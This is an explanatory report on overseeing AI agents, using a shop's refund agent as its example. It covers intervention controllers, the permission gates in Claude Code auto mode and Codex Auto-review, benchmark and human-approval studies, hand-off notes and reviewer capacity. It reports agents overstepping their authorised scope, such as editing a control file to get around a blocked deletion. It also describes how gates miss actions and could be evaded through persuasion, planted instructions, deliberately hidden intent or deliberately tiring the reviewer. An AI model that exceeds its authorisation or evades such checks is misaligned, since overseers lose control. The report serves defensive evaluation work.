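Duan and colleagues trained a predictor to estimate, when an error occurs, whether the agent will correct it. Across three agents, it identified 59% to 75% of the errors that the agents would not correct. They didn't test whether intervening on those errors helped. *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (2026) tests the effect of intervening with a controller that can refresh the agent's view of the environment. The controller predicts the outcome with and without a refresh, and refreshes only when it predicts a benefit. This raised success by 3.0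 points over 300 runs, compared with 2.0 points for a rule that refreshed about as often but in response to unusual observations. The controller never intervened in the 75 runs where the agent's view was already accurate.

Limiting repeated interventions can help too. In *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026), continuous intervention lowered the score on a simulated benchmark, while a rule that returned control to the agent after three repeated choices raised it.

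For the refund agent, these results suggest that the controller should wait two or three steps after a failed search or a wrong lookup, because the agent can often correct these errors itself, but they give no reason to wait when the next step is a payment.

### A pilot before deployment

Vasudev and colleagues recommend a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks with and without the controller. With one addition, the shop could do this as follows:

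1. Choose 50 past requests that represent normal work, and build simulated customers for them.
2. Run the agent on every request without the controller, then again with it, from the same starting point.
3. Count the recoveries and disruptions, and calculate *p*, *r*, *d* and the break-even point.
4. Run the agent without the controller once more and count how many results change by chance.
5. Switch the controller on only if *p* is above the break-even point by a clear margin.

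Step 4 is the addition, and it matters because an agent's results can vary between runs of the same task. If an agent had an 11% chance of success on every task, a controller that did nothing would appear to have a recovery rate of 11% and a disruption rate of 89%. Much of the ALFWorld pilot's 12% recovery rate and 56% disruption rate may therefore be due to chance. The difference in overall success doesn't have this bias.

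Fifty tasks are enough to detect serious harm but not a small benefit. If the controller changes the results of six tasks, all six must change in the same direction, a shift of 12 points, before chance becomes an unlikely explanation (a probability of about 3%). A collapse like MiniMax's would mean about 13 lost tasks, but a gain of 2.8 points would be too small to detect. Small technical changes can also affect the result. When Zhao and colleagues reused stored computations to save work, a few of HiSentinel's decisions changed, and the number of solved issues fell from 22 to 18.

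If disruptions outnumber recoveries, Vasudev and colleagues suggest running the task twice and choosing the better result. This would have gained 6.7 to 11 points on HotpotQA if the better result were always chosen. The shop could do this when drafting a reply, but not when making a payment.

A reliable agent is the hardest to help. If the refund agent fails 10% of the time, 50 requests contain only about five failures, too few to estimate *r*. The shop could add a separate set of requests that the agent has failed before, while still using the real failure rate in the formula. With HiSentinel's rates, the controller would lower this agent's success rate by 3.7 percentage points, because it would disrupt more of the 90% of runs that would have succeeded than it would recover from the 10% that would have failed. At the same recovery rate, the controller would help only if it disrupted fewer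 than about 2.5% of the good runs.

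## Screening an agent's actions before they run

Irreversible actions, such as making a payment or deleting a database, need a permission gate. Two coding agents have gates with published error rates: Anthropic's Claude Code, with auto mode, and OpenAI's Codex, with Auto-review. In both, a language model decides whether to approve each risky command, instead of a person. Outside researchers have tested both gates, and their results are also relevant to a refund agent.

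### How auto mode decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the original design. When the agent proposes an action, Claude Code goes through these steps:

1. It checks the user's written rules. An allow rule for running the project's tests lets that command through, and a deny rule blocks whatever it covers. Auto mode suspends allow rules that are broad enough to let the agent run any code, such as a rule that permits every Python command.
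2. Actions that only read go ahead without review, and so do edits to files in the project folder. Anthropic exempts these edits because developers can inspect them through version control, which keeps a record of every change.
3. Everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project, goes to a classifier, which is a separate language model. It first gives a yes-or-no verdict without reasoning, under instructions to block when in doubt.
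4. If this fast filter flags the action, the same model gets the same input again, with an instruction to reason carefully. If the second stage clears the action, it runs.
5. If the second stage also blocks the action, the agent gets the reason and can look for a safer way. After 3 blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code turns to the user.

The classifier has more than twenty default rules against actions such as destroying data, sending it outside the company or weakening security settings. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, a few rules hold whatever the user writes, but a user can override most of the others by naming the exact action. For example, asking the agent to "force-push this branch" permits it to overwrite the branch's shared history, but asking it to "clean up the repo" doesn't.

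Anthropic's classifier gets the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's own messages or the results of its tools. Anthropic leaves out the agent's messages so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve an action, for example by claiming that the user has already agreed. It leaves out tool results because files and web pages can contain planted instructions. In Anthropic's tests, including both made the classifier worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request. A version that got only the tool calls missed the fewest of these actions, but it blocked actions that users had clearly requested.

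Without tool results, the classifier can't always tell whether the agent's actions are based on real information. If the agent cancels job abc123, which the user never named, the agent may have found that ID in a list of the user's jobs or made it up.

Anthropic has since changed several details, according to its current documentation, *Permission modes*. Edits to certain protected files now go to the classifier, and an action doesn't run if the classifier returns no verdict. Before a command that would discard unsaved work, the classifier also receives information about whether there is any. The limits of 3 and 20 blocks remain, but reaching one no longer ends an unattended run as it did in the original version. The blocked action doesn't run, but the agent carries on and can keep trying.

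### What the second stage gains and loses

Anthropic measured false alarms on employees' ordinary work and misses on two sets of dangerous actions.

| Test set | Measure | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by employees | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions beyond what the user had authorised | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

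The gate blocks an action only if both stages block it, so the second stage can only remove blocks. Out of 10,000 harmless calls, the fast first stage would block 850, and the second stage would clear about 810 of those. The second stage would also clear about 11% of the real dangerous actions the first stage had caught. It is slower but adds little overhead, because it runs only on flagged actions and can reuse most of the first stage's computation.

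The 17% miss rate comes from about 9 missed dangerous actions in 52 cases, with a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so they exclude overreach that nobody noticed. That kind of overreach may also be harder for a classifier to catch.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but accepted weak evidence that the user had consented to it. For example, one user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the classifier treated this as permission for a force-push. Changes to the prompt either failed to fix this problem or did more harm than good.

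Even a 0.4% false-alarm rate gives a session with 100 harmless calls a one-in-three chance of at least one false alarm, if the errors are independent. This is why a block in auto mode doesn't end the session.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, later tested the classifier by inserting synthetic harmful actions into records of real coding work. In response, Anthropic gave the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository is public. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the miss rate on Apollo's cases fell from 12% to 7%. On cases that Anthropic had never received, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Anthropic warns that Apollo's cases are deliberately harsh, so the 7% doesn't estimate the miss rate in ordinary use.

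### A sandbox with a reviewer at its boundary

Codex relies first on a sandbox, a restricted environment where the agent can read files, edit one folder and run local commands, normally without network access. Actions within these limits need no review. The agent must request approval for anything else, such as visiting a website or editing a file in another folder. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes how Codex sends that request to a reviewer, a separate Codex agent whose only job is to decide whether the action should run.

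The reviewer gets the proposed action and a short record of the work so far, including the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, its tool calls and the results of those calls, which the classifier in auto mode doesn't get. The reviewer doesn't get the agent's hidden reasoning. It can look up missing facts without changing anything, but it rarely does.

After a denial, the agent gets the reviewer's reason and is told to find a materially safer way or ask the user, and not to use a workaround to reach the same result. Codex interrupts the agent after 3 denials in a row, or 10 within the last 50 reviews. A user can approve one denied action for one retry, but the reviewer checks the retry too. Faramesh also runs a fresh evaluation after an approval.

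*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied 7. The agent found a safer way after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. With manual approval, people would have had to answer all 720 requests. The proportions depend on the task and on how restrictive the sandbox is.

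The reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests that users had approved. The other 0.9% aren't necessarily false alarms, since users sometimes approve harmful commands without reading them properly.

The reviewer caught 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent went too far, for example by weakening security or doing something irreversible. Trębacz and colleagues don't give the number of cases, so readers can't calculate a confidence interval. The 9.7% miss rate isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's 17%, which was measured on real cases. Anthropic's gate also had a lower miss rate on synthetic cases than on real ones, although its synthetic cases covered a different kind of harm.

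A sandbox is useful because its limits don't depend on a model's judgement. But the reviewer never checks actions that stay inside the sandbox, so the agent can still delete good work in the folder it is allowed to edit.

### Ambiguous requests and AmPermBench

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on requests with a clear goal but unclear limits. Their benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 requests to delete old code branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or remove stored files. The requests vary in wording, from exact commands to vague remarks; in scope, from one named item to a range of items; and in stakes, from low-stakes systems to production. Each has a fixed list of what the agent may change. For instance, "Cancel my stale job for ticket 4812" covers one job, while jobs with very similar names belong to other people.

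The agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, worked in isolated environments with simulated tools and attempted 253 actions that changed something. A language model labeled each action by comparing it with the list. A person checked 50 of the labels and agreed with 44.

| Actions | Unauthorised | Missed | Authorised | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 142 | 115 (81.0%) | 111 | 22 (19.8%) |
| 160 that reached the classifier | 91 | 64 (70.3%) | 69 | 22 (31.9%) |
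| 93 file edits outside its scope | 51 | 51 (100%) | 42 | 0 |

The file edits, 36.8% of all actions, fell under the exemption for the project folder. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for removing stored files, it edited the file that listed them, which had the same effect. It was not trying to evade the gate. On these clean-up tasks, the gate missed 78 of 84 unauthorised actions, including 49 file edits. A developer can review a change to source code before anyone uses it, but a change to a file that controls live jobs may take effect immediately. The current documentation still exempts most edits in the project folder.

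If a shop screens only calls to its refund function, an agent that can also issue store credit or change the price on an order could still do either without being screened.

The 81.0% is consistent with Anthropic's 17%, as Ji and colleagues point out. The fairer comparison is with 70.3%, which excludes the actions the classifier never received. The mix of cases can explain the rest of the difference. Suppose a gate misses 10% of clear violations and 75% of ambiguous ones. It would miss 16.5% of a set in which 10% of cases are ambiguous, and about 70% of a set in which 93% are. Anthropic's cases were violations that someone had noticed in ordinary work, while AmPermBench deliberately puts permitted and forbidden targets side by side.

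The false-alarm rate depends just as much on the work. An agent would reach the limit of 20 blocks through false alarms alone after about 5,000 harmless calls at a rate of 0.4%, but after only about 63 at 31.9%.

The classifier also seemed to react more to signs of danger than to whether the action was permitted. When requests involved production systems rather than low-stakes ones, misses fell from 88.1% to 74.7%, but false alarms rose from 9.2% to 34.8%. Over the whole benchmark, auto mode raised the share of tasks completed safely from 29.7% to 32.8%, a difference of four tasks that could easily be due to chance.

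### Limits that nobody has stated

A gate can't enforce a limit it hasn't been given. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, ran the AmPermBench tasks in November on newer versions of Claude Code and Codex, and on Qwen Code, another coding agent with an automatic gate. They counted only actions that reached each gate. They then added a sentence to each request stating what the agent could change, such as only the user's files for one project in the development area, and reran the gates on the same recorded actions.

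| Gate | Misses, original request | False alarms, original request | Misses, limits stated | False alarms, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) | 8% | 2% |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) | 20–26% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) | 20% | 2% |

With the original requests, none of the gates reliably distinguished authorised actions from unauthorised ones. Codex and Qwen Code blocked a slightly larger share of the authorised actions than of the unauthorised ones. The table isn't a ranking of the products, because each gate judged its own agent's actions.

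This result also doesn't show that auto mode has improved since Ji and colleagues tested it. The 54% is based on only 24 unauthorised actions, so its 95% confidence interval is about 35% to 72%, which includes the earlier 70.3%. The gate's verdicts also varied between runs. When Yang and colleagues resubmitted the same 24 actions with the original requests, the gate missed 10 in one run and 16 in another.

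Of the 143 unauthorised actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared in neither the request nor the tool results, so it is a little harsh to call all of these the gate's errors. *SteerBench-Work* (2026) makes a similar argument about false alarms, that holding an authorised action may be the right decision when permission is truly unclear. A third verdict, like Faramesh's "defer", would suit such cases better than a choice between running the action and blocking it.

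Stating the limits also changed what the agents did. When Yang and colleagues repeated the tasks with the extra sentence, none of the 384 runs contained an unauthorised action, so the gates had nothing to catch. The share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code and from 34% to 99% for Codex. But these sentences came from the benchmark's answer key, so they were complete and correct, while rules that people write for real work will have gaps.

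Using a stronger model did not make up for a lack of clear limits. With a larger model as the reviewer, Codex missed 82 of the 84 unauthorised actions instead of 77, and Qwen Code missed 26 of 35 instead of 25. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the classifier, Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to 1, but only because Opus refused all 197 second-stage requests and Claude Code blocks an action when it gets no verdict. False alarms on 224 legitimate actions from other tasks rose from 23 to 134, a failure that the miss count alone would have hidden.

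Tool results reduced misses only when the limits were stated. Yang and colleagues tested nine models with a common procedure. Adding tool results changed the average miss rate from 58% to 62% without stated limits, and from 9% to 2% with them. The drop was largest, from 60% to 4%, when the agent cancelled jobs by number, because only an earlier query showed who owned each job. Anthropic's decision to withhold tool results therefore has a measurable drawback, which it has to weigh against the protection from planted instructions.

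OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* explains that Codex's reviewer can automatically approve low-risk actions, and high-risk ones if the user has sufficiently authorised them. In one run with stated limits, the reviewer gave 76 of the 84 unauthorised actions a low authorisation rating. It blocked all 46 of those it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 it rated medium-risk, usually because the effect was small or reversible. A refund gate with the same policy might rate a €30 refund as unauthorised and still approve it. If the shop wants its limits to be binding, the gate has to block any unauthorised payment, whatever the amount.

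The shop also has to decide who can approve an action. In a coding session, the user is usually entitled to do so, but the shop's users are customers, so a gate copied directly from auto mode could let them approve their own refunds. The permitted orders, amounts and payment methods have to come from the shop's policy, and the gate should treat customers' messages as claims to check.

### Comparing flagged sessions

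Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most of its Claude Code plans in August 2026. It justified the change with a study of 1,053 paid testers and a comparison of real sessions from May and June. The comparison used sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model rated how severe any harm was, from 0 to 10, and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity rating of 7 means damage such as deleting rows from a production database. The agent did unrequested harm rated 7 or higher in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. The gap appeared at every level of severity.

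These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't show how common serious harm was across all sessions. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, 24 of which contained serious harm. If the safety system flagged 381 manual sessions and 1,000 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, although harm was equally common in both modes. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions each mode had or what share of them its system flagged.

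Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in their tasks and experience. Some of the harm in manual sessions may have come from commands nobody reviewed, since almost half of active command-line users had written rules that let some shell commands skip approval. The comparison suggests that auto mode is at least as safe as manual approval as people actually use it, but an experiment that randomly assigned the mode would give much better evidence. The comparison doesn't justify replacing a careful reviewer, and Anthropic writes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who checks every action carefully.

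### No guarantee of security

Both companies warn against relying on these gates alone. Anthropic states in its documentation that auto mode "does not guarantee safety" and advises against using it in place of review for sensitive operations. OpenAI writes that Auto-review "is not a deterministic security guarantee". Testers posing as attackers have gotten harmful actions past both gates. Trębacz and colleagues add that Auto-review can't protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions, because such a model could make a harmful request look harmless or act entirely within the sandbox.

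Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about the security of language models, accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to approve a constant stream of commands. But in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), he also asks for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results, and prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. The refund agent needs access to payments, but the shop can restrict that access. For example, the payment system can refuse any refund that exceeds the price of the order or goes to a card other than the one the customer paid with.

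## Handing the task to a person

Fixed limits on payments can stop a refund to the wrong card, but some refunds within those limits need someone's judgement. Earlier examples assumed that the supervisor who gets these cases is right 95% of the time. A supervisor who studies the order and decides from the records might be that accurate, but one who answers a stream of approval prompts may be much less accurate.

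### A test with 1,053 people

Anthropic justified making auto mode the default with a study that compared people with the classifier. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the dangerous command, which never ran.

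The testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers refused only 6 that the classifier had let through.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 |

How an organization combines the classifier with human review therefore matters a lot. If either could stop a command, they would have stopped 943 of the 1,053, barely more than the classifier alone. If the classifier only flagged commands and a person made the final decision, they would have stopped 137, or 13%. The testers didn't know what the classifier had decided. A prompt that gave a reason for concern might have made them more careful, but a person can still approve a command that the classifier correctly blocked.

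The testers also did worse as sessions went on. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This fits approval fatigue, the tendency to stop reading prompts after approving many harmless ones. But Anthropic doesn't say whether the timing of the dangerous prompt was random, so the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been those who clicked through fastest from the start.

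Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had little to lose because the code wasn't theirs and the environment existed only for the study. A developer whose own database is at risk might read more carefully. The commands were also clearly dangerous, which made them easier for the classifier to catch. It missed more in the earlier tests with real overreach and ambiguous requests. Finally, a gate that blocked every command would have scored 100% in this experiment, and Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate to show how often the classifier blocked safe ones.

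### Independent studies of approval

People did much better in an independent experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant for a day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions, such as reading bank transactions or buying a lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions and about 6% of the actions the task required.

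The difference from 13.6% probably has several causes. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, and more than a third of the actions were overreach, so participants had reason to stay alert. The type of overreach also mattered, since 88% approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% approved a public post about the trip.

Fewer prompts did not make people more careful in this short session. In another group, a model approved eight safe actions automatically, which cut the number of prompts from 18 to 10. These participants blocked 53.9% of the overreach, slightly less than the group that had to review every action.

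For the shop, such differences can matter more than the quality of the controller. In the earlier example, the agent got 100 of 1,000 refunds wrong and the controller stopped 80 of those. If the supervisor refused all 80, 20 wrong refunds would still go through. At Yan's rate of 59.6%, about 52 would go through, and at the testers' rate of 13.6%, about 89 would.

Surveys suggest that developers know their attention is limited. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission prompts, 47.7% said they read them carefully, 20.6% said they approve by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. Most said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more closely. These answers are self-reported, so respondents may have overstated how careful they are.

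People who review an agent's code carefully don't always review its actions carefully. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who didn't, so warning people about the risks may not be enough.

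People can also miss errors even when they are looking for them. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each supervise a coding agent on six short tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the automatic checks didn't catch. Participants had been told that the checks covered only basic functions, but they fixed the defect in only 28 of 71 cases. In 79% of the cases where they missed it, they still rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5, so asking supervisors whether they are sure would reveal little.

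People were more alert after a visible failure, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed its checks, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the failure and the defect. The groups are small, but a supervisor who has just caught a bad refund may become less watchful after a single good one.

### Plans and single actions

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 3% of permission requests but 39% of the plans that the agent submits before starting work. This suggests that people are more useful when they judge the agent's whole plan than when they approve individual actions. They review a plan once per task, instead of answering dozens of permission requests, and it concerns the goal, which the user knows better than anyone. Whether a particular shell command is safe is a technical question that many users can't answer at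 a glance.

The gap has other possible explanations. Most commands are harmless, so even a perfectly careful user would reject few of them. Rejecting a plan is often a way to ask for changes, and people who ask for a plan usually want to discuss it. A rejection rate also doesn't show how many bad plans users approved. To find out, Anthropic would have to plant dangerous steps in plans, as its study did with single commands.

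Plans can also give false reassurance. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), people checked the work of an agent that used websites. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said the agent's process looked reasonable. They found the fewest errors with the flowchart, which emphasised the process most of the three summary designs. An agent with a sensible plan can still issue a wrong refund if it opens the wrong order.

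Asking people to set general rules in advance did not work well either. A third group in Yan's experiment chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions when the agent was about to act, and they approved two-thirds of the overreach they were asked about. Overall, this group blocked only about 40% of the overreach.

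The shop could combine a decision about the whole case with checks on each step. The supervisor would approve "refund up to €400 on this order, to the original card, once the courier confirms the damage", and the gate would check each payment against those terms. This would also give the gate the explicit limits that made a big difference in the permission tests by Yang and colleagues.

### What a hand-off must contain

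The supervisor can judge a case only from the information sent with it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files. User review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run.

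A useful hand-off has five parts. For the coffee machine, they might look like this:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Exact action and arguments | Refund €400 for the coffee machine to the card used for the order; not yet paid |
| Reason for stopping | Above the €200 limit, and the courier's record shows an undamaged parcel |
| State of the work | Customer has sent two photographs; agent has promised an answer today but no money |
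| Options | Refund €400, send a €60 part, ask the courier for its report, or refuse |
| Deadline and default | 4:30 p.m.; if nobody answers, no payment, and the customer gets a message about the delay |

The reason for stopping also determines who should get the case. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026) proposes a standard format for such exchanges. An agent that shouldn't decide a case declares an abstention with a category, such as insufficient evidence, a policy conflict or a limit on its authority. A coordinating service records the abstention and escalates the case to a suitable person or group. The shop could send cases that lack evidence to someone who can call the courier, and cases beyond the agent's authority to a manager who can approve larger sums. The category also distinguishes a deliberate abstention from a crash or a timeout in the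 log.

CHAP has a lighter procedure, called a whisper, for small questions. Suppose a customer has two open orders and asks to cancel "my order". The agent sends a person a question with a fixed set of answers, a time limit and a default that applies if no answer arrives. The person can answer with one click, without reviewing the whole case. The default has to be harmless, so here the agent should cancel neither order if no one answers. CHAP is a draft, and Shahid and colleagues leave evaluating it in real use to future work.

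The supervisor's options should also distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out an approach, as Salerno and colleagues recommend. If the supervisor refuses a €400 refund because the claim looks fraudulent, the agent shouldn't then propose €390 of store credit.

A clearer display won't necessarily improve the decision. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and tested it on 12 people. Participants found errors faster than with the usual list of steps, but their accuracy hardly changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. A hand-off should therefore link to the evidence itself, such as the photographs and the courier's record, and not just summarise it.

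### How requirements weaken in a summary

A summary can mention a problem and still lose the instruction that went with it. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied this in 1,296 simulated office tasks with six model configurations. In each task, a model with the full record correctly identified a missing condition, such as a security review required before a document could be sent outside the company. A model then wrote a hand-off note, and another model chose an action based on the note, without access to the full policy. In one case, the note described the missing approval as a formality that should not hold up the deadline, and the next model asked to send the document.

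| How the note treated the requirement | Requirement weakened or lost | Forbidden action chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Copied it directly | 0% | 0% |
| Shortened it but kept the fields | 27.8% | 0% |
| Worked it into an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Left the approval for the next party to sort out | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Summarised it several times | 97.2% | 31.9% |

Sun and colleagues then repaired 64 damaged notes by adding four fields: that the action must stop, what condition is missing, who can resolve it and what to do in the meantime. The share of runs with a forbidden action fell from 85.2% to 0%. It was 7.0% when the explicit stop was left out, while leaving out any one of the other fields made no difference to the actions. Telling the receiving model to check for authorisation also cut the share, to 1.6%, but left the note defective for whoever read it next.

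These rates don't carry over directly to people. The receiving models had instructions to trust the note and not to let mere caveats stop them, and many of the notes came from prompts designed to weaken the requirement. A supervisor could open the order and check, but a busy one may well rely on the note, and "courier report still pending" is easier to pass over than "do not pay until the courier confirms the damage". The controller can avoid the problem by using ordinary code to copy the four fields from its own record and letting a model summarise only the conversation.

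### How many cases one person can review

Suppose a review takes six minutes on average, so the supervisor can decide ten cases an hour. If cases arrive at random and vary in length, a standard queueing formula gives the average time from escalation to decision:

*W* = *m* / (1 − *λm*/60)

Here *m* is the number of minutes each review takes and *λ* is the number of escalations per hour. The load, *λm*/60, is the fraction of time the supervisor is busy.

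| Escalations per hour | Load | Average time to a decision | Decisions that take over 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 12 minutes | 8% |
| 8 | 80% | 30 minutes | 37% |
| 9 | 90% | 1 hour | 61% |
| 9.5 | 95% | 2 hours | 78% |
| 12 | 120% | Keeps growing | – |

These are long-run averages, so a single shift may not reach the worst of them. Reviews back up well before the load reaches 100%, because a supervisor who is idle in a quiet hour can't use that time to get ahead on the cases that arrive in a busy one. At 12 escalations an hour, the backlog grows by two cases every hour, and about 16 customers are waiting after an eight-hour day. If the shop refuses every refund still undecided at the deadline, many of those customers will be refused only because the supervisor was busy.

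False alarms use up much of this capacity. Suppose the shop gets 50 refund requests an hour and the agent and controller have the error rates from the earlier example. The controller escalates 4 wrong refunds and 4.5 right ones an hour, and a decision takes 40 minutes on average. Lowering the false-alarm rate from 10% to 5% cuts the average to 16 minutes. A learned hand-over rule can account for such limits.

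The supervisor could also clear the queue by reviewing faster, but might then miss more defects. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, people spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though some of the extra time went into the repair.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulates a reviewer with limited attention who catches everything up to a set number of reviews, then becomes 2 percentage points less reliable with each further one, down to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 50 reviews and 125 difficult actions, escalating everything let 39% of dangerous actions through, while escalating 72% of the actions let only 22% through. An attacker could exploit this by sending many harmless requests to tire the reviewer before sending the harmful one.

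Turan assumed this fatigue curve rather than measuring it in people, so the result shows only that more review can make a system less safe if attention declines in this way. The drop from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment is consistent with such a decline, but those testers missed most dangerous commands even at the start. The shop can measure its own supervisor's decline by comparing decisions from early and late in a shift.

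### The case for keeping people

Low catch rates are a good reason not to have people approve every action, but a weaker reason not to have them make a few important decisions. A supervisor with three cases an hour can spend ten minutes on each and check facts that neither the agent nor the controller has. Someone who knows the shop's unwritten rules could also catch violations that no classifier can infer from the record, which were the most common kind in the November permission tests.

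Some decisions also need authority that a controller doesn't have. The shop may want to give a loyal customer more than its policy allows, and a classifier that enforces the policy isn't authorised to make an exception. In one of CHAP's examples, a goodwill credit exceeds a single reviewer's limit, so several authorised people have to vote on it. A manager can also change the policy after a case shows it is unfair.

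Another reason to hand the task to a person is accountability. If the shop wrongly refuses a refund, the customer can ask a named person to explain and correct the decision. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who normally uses auto mode but checks each tool call by hand when working on production systems, because "you're still responsible for what happens". An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, reviews code comments for other teams before they go out. Anthropic published these accounts to promote auto mode, but they match its warning about sensitive operations.

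But making someone responsible doesn't by itself make them more attentive. A supervisor who has eight seconds per case, about the average in Yan's experiment, takes the blame for errors without a fair chance of finding them. If the shop keeps a supervisor in charge of large refunds, it should give them few enough cases to investigate each one, and their approval should not switch off the automatic checks.

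## How controllers perform when conditions change

A supervisor may be much less accurate at noon than at nine in the morning, but a controller tuned on the morning's decisions will keep handing over cases by the same rule. Other conditions can also change after tuning.

The inputs change if the shop starts selling furniture. The frequency of outcomes changes if a faulty batch of coffee machines doubles the share of claims that deserve a full refund, even though each claim looks like earlier ones. The available options change when the shop introduces store credit or runs out of replacement parts. The agent's model changes when the provider releases a new version, which may answer the same request differently. The receiver changes through fatigue, practice or staff turnover. Several of these changes often happen together. For example, AmPermBench gave auto mode vaguer requests than it handles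 in ordinary work and a much larger share of unauthorised actions.

### Losing the ranking or losing the threshold

When conditions change, a controller's signal may stop ranking failures above successes. Or the ranking may stay as good as before while all the scores shift, so the old threshold is wrong.

Suppose wrong refunds used to get risk scores between 0.6 and 0.9 and right ones between 0.1 and 0.4, and the controller stopped every refund that scored above 0.5. After a change of model, wrong refunds score between 0.35 and 0.45 and right ones between 0.05 and 0.2. The AUROC is still 1, but the controller now stops nothing. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 fixes this. If right and wrong refunds are instead mixed randomly between 0.1 and 0.4, the AUROC is 0.5 and no threshold helps, so the shop has to refit the signal or find another one. The shop can tell which problem it has by labelling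 some new cases and calculating the AUROC before moving the threshold.

### Reweighting old cases

When only the mix of inputs has changed, the shop may be able to reuse its old labels. Each old case gets a weight equal to the density ratio:

*w*(*x*) = *q*(*x*) / *p*(*x*)

Here *p*(*x*) is how common cases like *x* were in the calibration data, and *q*(*x*) is how common they are now. The estimated error rate above the threshold is then

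Σ *wᵢeᵢ* / Σ *wᵢ*

summing over the old cases that pass the threshold, with *eᵢ* equal to 1 if the agent was wrong and 0 if it was right.

In an earlier example, 90% of the refunds the agent handled were ordinary returns with 1% errors and 10% were warranty claims with 11% errors, which gave 2% overall. If warranty claims grow to half of the total, each old ordinary return gets a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 and each old warranty claim gets 0.5/0.1 = 5. The reweighted error rate is 6%, and the shop can calculate it without labelling any new refunds. The estimate is less precise because, among 400 old cases, the 40 warranty claims now carry half of the weight. By a standard approximation, (Σ*w*)²/Σ*w*², the 400 cases give about as much information as 144 cases from the new mix would.

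Reweighting assumes that the agent's error rate on each kind of case has stayed the same, a condition known as covariate shift. A new model or a new returns policy breaks this assumption, because the agent may answer the same request differently or the correct answer may have changed.

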